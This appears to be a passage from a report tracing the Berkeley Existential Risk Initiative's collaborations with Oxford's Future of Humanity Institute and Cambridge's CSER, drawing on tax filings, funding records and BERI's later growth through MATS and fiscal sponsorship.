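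Having an outside buyer did not guarantee that FHI could get around the university. Early in the pandemic, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a COVID-19 forecasting project and wanted to extend it to the whole world, partly to warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but according to Ough, the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, in part because the money was for hiring outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. BERI hires software engineers for research groups, and FHI was one of its active collaborators by July 2020, but Ough does not mention BERI, and no source says whether anyone asked it to help.

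The largest recommendation for the BERI-FHI collaboration came in the first half of 2021, a few months after the hiring freeze began. No source links the recommendation to the freeze, and SFF was also recommending large sums for BERI's work with Stanford and CHAI, where there was no known freeze. The timing suggests, but does not show, that donors were deliberately avoiding the faculty.

### The last traces of FHI in BERI's records

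BERI's *Mission* page listed FHI, CSER and CHAI as collaborators in 2021. That is also the last year in which a donor to BERI listed FHI as the purpose of a gift, according to tax filings compiled by Grantable. The later filings mention other collaborations. Some of the later gifts could still have been for FHI, because several of the largest donors listed only general purposes such as "Public Safety" or "Human Services".

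BERI's returns do not show when it last spent money on FHI. Those for 2022, 2023 and 2024 name the University of Oxford instead of FHI, and BERI could have been working with someone else there. The description of the main collaborations in the 2024 return on Siviq also repeats the previous year's word for word, so BERI may have copied it. BERI's annual reports might narrow down the date, but its *Transparency* page, updated in July 2025, lists none for 2024, the year FHI closed.

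It is also unclear what happened to any unspent money. Siviq shows that BERI returned $389,745 in grant funds in 2023. BERI returned another $16,509 in 2024. Neither return names the donor or the project. The first sum is large enough to have included much of the money earmarked for FHI, but BERI was handling many other grants at the time.

BERI's funds that donors had restricted to particular purposes fell by about $2 million in 2024, to $3,417,934. BERI paid $1,521,400 that year to MATS Research, the charity behind a training programme BERI had supported, which could account for most of the fall.

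BERI has not published a list of the people it employed to work with FHI, or said what happened to them when the institute closed. It reported 25 staff working on collaborations in Europe in both 2023 and 2024. Its spending on that work fell from $249,413 to $171,223, which might partly reflect FHI's closure. But the end of other European projects could equally explain the drop, and FHI was already very small by then.

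People who left a group did not automatically keep BERI's support, as the survey respondent who lost it had found. Of FHI's researchers, Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded an AI safety start-up. According to Ough, Toby Ord moved to AI governance work at the Oxford Martin School. No source records whether BERI helped any of the three after FHI closed.

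### CSER's collaboration

CSER has continued. The page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy lists 18 members and describes current research, but does not mention BERI.

The evidence that BERI kept working with CSER is weaker. BERI's returns for 2023 and 2024 list the University of Cambridge among its main collaborations, but they do not name CSER. BERI might have been helping other Cambridge researchers, such as David Krueger, who was supervising a doctoral student in AI safety there in 2021, according to Bergal and colleagues. BERI's website still linked to CSER's after April 2024, but it also linked to FHI's, so the links are weak evidence that either collaboration was active.

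The last firm evidence of the CSER collaboration dates from 2021, and there is no announcement that it ended. It may have lapsed once the earmarked money ran out, or it may have continued at a low level, with BERI paying for small requests from its general funds. FHI's closure doesn't help determine which happened, because Cambridge is not known to have imposed a similar freeze and CSER could still receive gifts through the university.

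### BERI's work since then

BERI was growing while FHI shrank. In July 2023, it invited university groups and individual academics to apply for trial collaborations by the end of August. The following January, BERI (2024) reported that it was working with 37 university groups. It had taken on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any previous year, and its full-time core staff had grown from one person to two. Open Philanthropy then recommended $70,000 to help BERI take on more collaborators in 2024.

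The trials were a small part of BERI's budget. In 2023, BERI spent $220,664 on them and $2,262,810 on its main university collaborations, according to Siviq. Its largest programme was ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), which brings people to Berkeley for ten weeks of AI safety research with experienced mentors. MATS cost $3,722,621, or 60% of BERI's programme spending. The following year, BERI spent more on the main collaborations than on MATS.

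By 2026, BERI described its work as a combination of university collaborations and "fiscally sponsored projects". In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity provides the legal and financial home for a project that has no charity of its own. BERI offers these teams financial management, human resources, grant administration and help with compliance, a much broader service than buying things a university is slow to buy.

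BERI has spent more than $33 million on programmes since 2017, according to its home page. The page also says that BERI has supported over 150 groups and projects, but elsewhere gives the number as 115 or 105.
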